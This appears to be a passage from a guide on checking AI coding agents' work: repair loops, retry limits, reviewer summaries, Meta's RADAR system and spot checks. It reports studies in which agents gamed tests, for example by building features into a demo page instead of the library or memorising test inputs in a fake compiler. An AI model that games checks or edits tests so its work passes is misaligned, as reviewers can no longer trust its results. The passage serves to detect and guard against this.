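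Most pull requests in both migrations received no decision. Neither migration was urgent, and even a well-tested change takes up somebody's time. Some rejected work was still useful. In 34 of the 51 repositories that rejected a Python change, the owners later did the migration themselves, and 14 of them reused most of the generated changes.

### Repair loops

In a *repair loop*, the agent gets the error message from a failed check, changes its work and tries again until the work passes the gate or the agent reaches a limit. According to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), when a check fails in Google's system, a model that has learned from past failures and their fixes can attempt such a repair.

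Loops save review time because people don't have to report faults that the agent can fix. But they save less than the worked example suggests, since the figure of 268 hours holds only if rejected changes never come back. If the agent repaired and resubmitted all 195 rejected changes, reviewers would again have 1,000 changes to read, but they would send back 45 bad ones instead of 120. If each change they send back needs a second review, the gates save 25 hours instead of 65.

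In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) had three models try to fix security problems in 50 Terraform files. A fix counted if the scanner Checkov stopped reporting the problem and found no new ones. The models fixed 32 to 50 percent of the files on the first attempt, depending on the model and the prompt, and 68 to 92 percent with up to two retries. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 17 files on its first attempt, 28 on its second and only one on its third. Over a larger set that included Kubernetes files, retries raised its cost per successful fix from 2.9 to 4.7 cents, which is trivial compared with the cost of a reviewer's time.

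Other studies also find that later retries add little. In Jouini's study, a loop raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 70.4 to 84.4 percent. It finished 83 percent of the tasks within two attempts, and nearly all the rest used all four without passing. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested loops of up to ten repairs with three inexpensive models. Most of the gain came from the first three or four repairs, and almost none came after the fifth to seventh. It therefore seems reasonable to allow two to four retries before a person takes over.

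Chauhan and Jouini both measured success with the same checks that guided the repairs, so their results can't show whether the work improved or the agents only learned to satisfy the checks.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, separated the two by using hidden tests. A model wrote a patch and a test for each of 449 bugs. If the patch failed the test, the model could revise either of them up to 15 times. The researchers then ran the project's own tests, which the model had not seen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results were:

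| When the patch passed the model's test | Patches | Failed the hidden tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Only after the loop | 22 | 14 | 63.6% |

A patch that passed late was thus about three times as likely to be wrong as one that passed earlier. For GPT-4o, 33.0 percent of the earlier passes were wrong, compared with 59.1 percent of the late ones. The models are old and few patches passed late, but the difference is large.

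One of the bugs was in how Django displays JSON data. The model's test contained one simple record, which the revised patch displayed correctly. But when a value could not be written as JSON, the patch showed the placeholder for an empty field, while the hidden tests expected the value itself.

The loop may not have caused all the extra failures. Bugs that a model fails to fix at first are probably harder, so more of its later patches would be wrong anyway. In either case, a late pass is weaker evidence for a reviewer.

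Agents can also satisfy a check in a way that defeats the purpose of the work. In *Building to the Test*, agents had to rebuild a data table as a library (reusable code for other programs). The tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to use the library. In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents delivered real libraries but passed only 148 to 189 of the 222 tests. In 11 of the 12 runs with access, they used the tests and passed at least 221. But in seven of those 11, they built one or more features directly into the demo page, and the library's version was unused or missing. When the researchers disabled one such library's resizing code, all 29 resizing tests still passed.

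More attempts don't reliably solve this problem. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) let agents test the individual features of a program, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. The agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones. Further rounds of work did not close the gap, and in the worst cases often widened it. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

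Repeated technical failures may also be a warning sign of gaming. In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), an audit flagged 45 runs for gaming the task, and 89 percent of them had repeated failures such as running out of memory. These failures may also have been common in honest runs, so the figure doesn't show that they caused the gaming.

In the worst case, a retry loop cancels the benefit of a gate. Suppose the agent in the worked example answers every failed test with another wrong version, and each version has a 50% chance of being caught. Of the 100 changes that do the wrong thing, 50 pass on the first try and about 94 have passed after three retries.

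A team can guard against this by keeping some tests out of the loop and running them only once, at the end. If the agent sees the results and tries again, those tests have become part of the loop. The agent also needs a way to dispute a verdict. *ExecCritic* (2026) allows up to five revisions but lets the agent submit a failing patch if the test appears to be wrong. A person should then decide whether the test is wrong.

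### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer needs more than a green mark. Suppose an agent adds gift cards to a shop's checkout. A useful summary might look like this:

| Heading | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Checked | All six packages exist, and the 212 older tests pass |
| Not checked | No test runs 14 of the 90 changed lines, which handle refunds |
| Unresolved | The dry run did not finish because a login had expired |
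| Attempts | The new tests passed on the third attempt, after the agent edited one of them |
| Changed behaviour | An order for $0.00 used to give an error and now succeeds |

The reviewer can see at once that refunds need attention and that the dry run needs repeating. Listing everything that nobody checked is impossible, but software can easily list the changed lines that no test ran. Such lines seem to be a useful warning. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, the model's test typically ran every changed line when a patch was correct, but less than 80 percent of them when a patch passed that test and failed the hidden ones.

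Software should copy the results for the reviewer directly from the gates, not from the agent's summary. At Bloomberg, a model writes each pull request's description from the recorded evidence and includes any warnings that remain after repair attempts. Jarmak recommends recording each verdict with the exact version of the artifact, the version of the check and the environment where the check ran. The reviewer can then tell whether the agent changed anything after the tests passed.

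The reviewer's decision must also have an effect. Jarmak distinguishes advisory review, where a change can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from effective review, where a rejection stops the change.

### When a change that passes still needs a person

A team with too many changes to read may let some of them skip review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that does this at Meta, where the number of changes per developer had risen 51 percent in a year. A change written by Meta's coding agent can skip review only if it meets four conditions:

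- That type of task has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and developers have rarely reversed or rejected its changes.
- The change doesn't touch open-source code, code subject to financial reporting rules or code that needs extra reviews.
- A model that predicts risk places the change among the safest 20 percent, or the safest 50 percent for approved task types with a good record.
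- A language model reads the change, finds no sign of risk and is confident that it is safe.

A change that fails any of these checks goes to a person. Approved changes also wait for a set time before they take effect, so someone can still reject them. Meta allows review of some human-written changes after they go live.

RADAR has deployed more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that are likely to be safe, so the comparison can't show whether human review would have prevented some of the remaining problems.

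Smaller teams can use simpler rules. A person should look at a change that has passed its gates if:

- it would be hard to reverse
- an important check was unresolved
- the agent edited a test or the settings of a gate
- it passed only after several attempts
- the request was vague enough to have more than one reasonable meaning

### Spot checks

The gates' own records can't show how many faults they miss. To estimate this, a team can have experienced people thoroughly examine a random sample of changes that passed, preferably without seeing the gates' results.

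In the worked example, 100 of the 805 changes that passed would contain about nine bad ones. That suggests that about 72 bad changes got through in total. If the team also examines the 195 rejected changes and finds that 125 were bad, the estimated detection rate is

125 / (125 + 72) = 63 percent.

The true detection rate in the example is 62.5 percent, but a real estimate would rarely come so close. With nine bad changes in a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be from 5 to 16 percent, which gives a detection rate between about 49 and 76 percent. Even if the sample contained no bad changes, the true share could still be about 3 percent, so the gates might still be missing some.

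The people who do the spot checks also miss faults. If they find only 60 percent of the bad changes, they will report five or six instead of nine, and the gates will look better than they are. Production incidents and later bug reports can reveal some of the faults the reviewers missed.

At an hour each, 100 thorough checks would take 100 hours, more than the 65 that the gates save in the example. The team could instead check 25 of every 1,000 changes and combine the results after 4,000 changes, as long as the agent and the gates have stayed much the same.

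A team can check risky changes more often than others, as long as it corrects for this when estimating how many bad changes passed. Suppose it examines every change that passed after three or more attempts, but only one in 20 of the rest. Each bad change it finds among the rest should then count as 20, because it stands for about 19 more that nobody examined.
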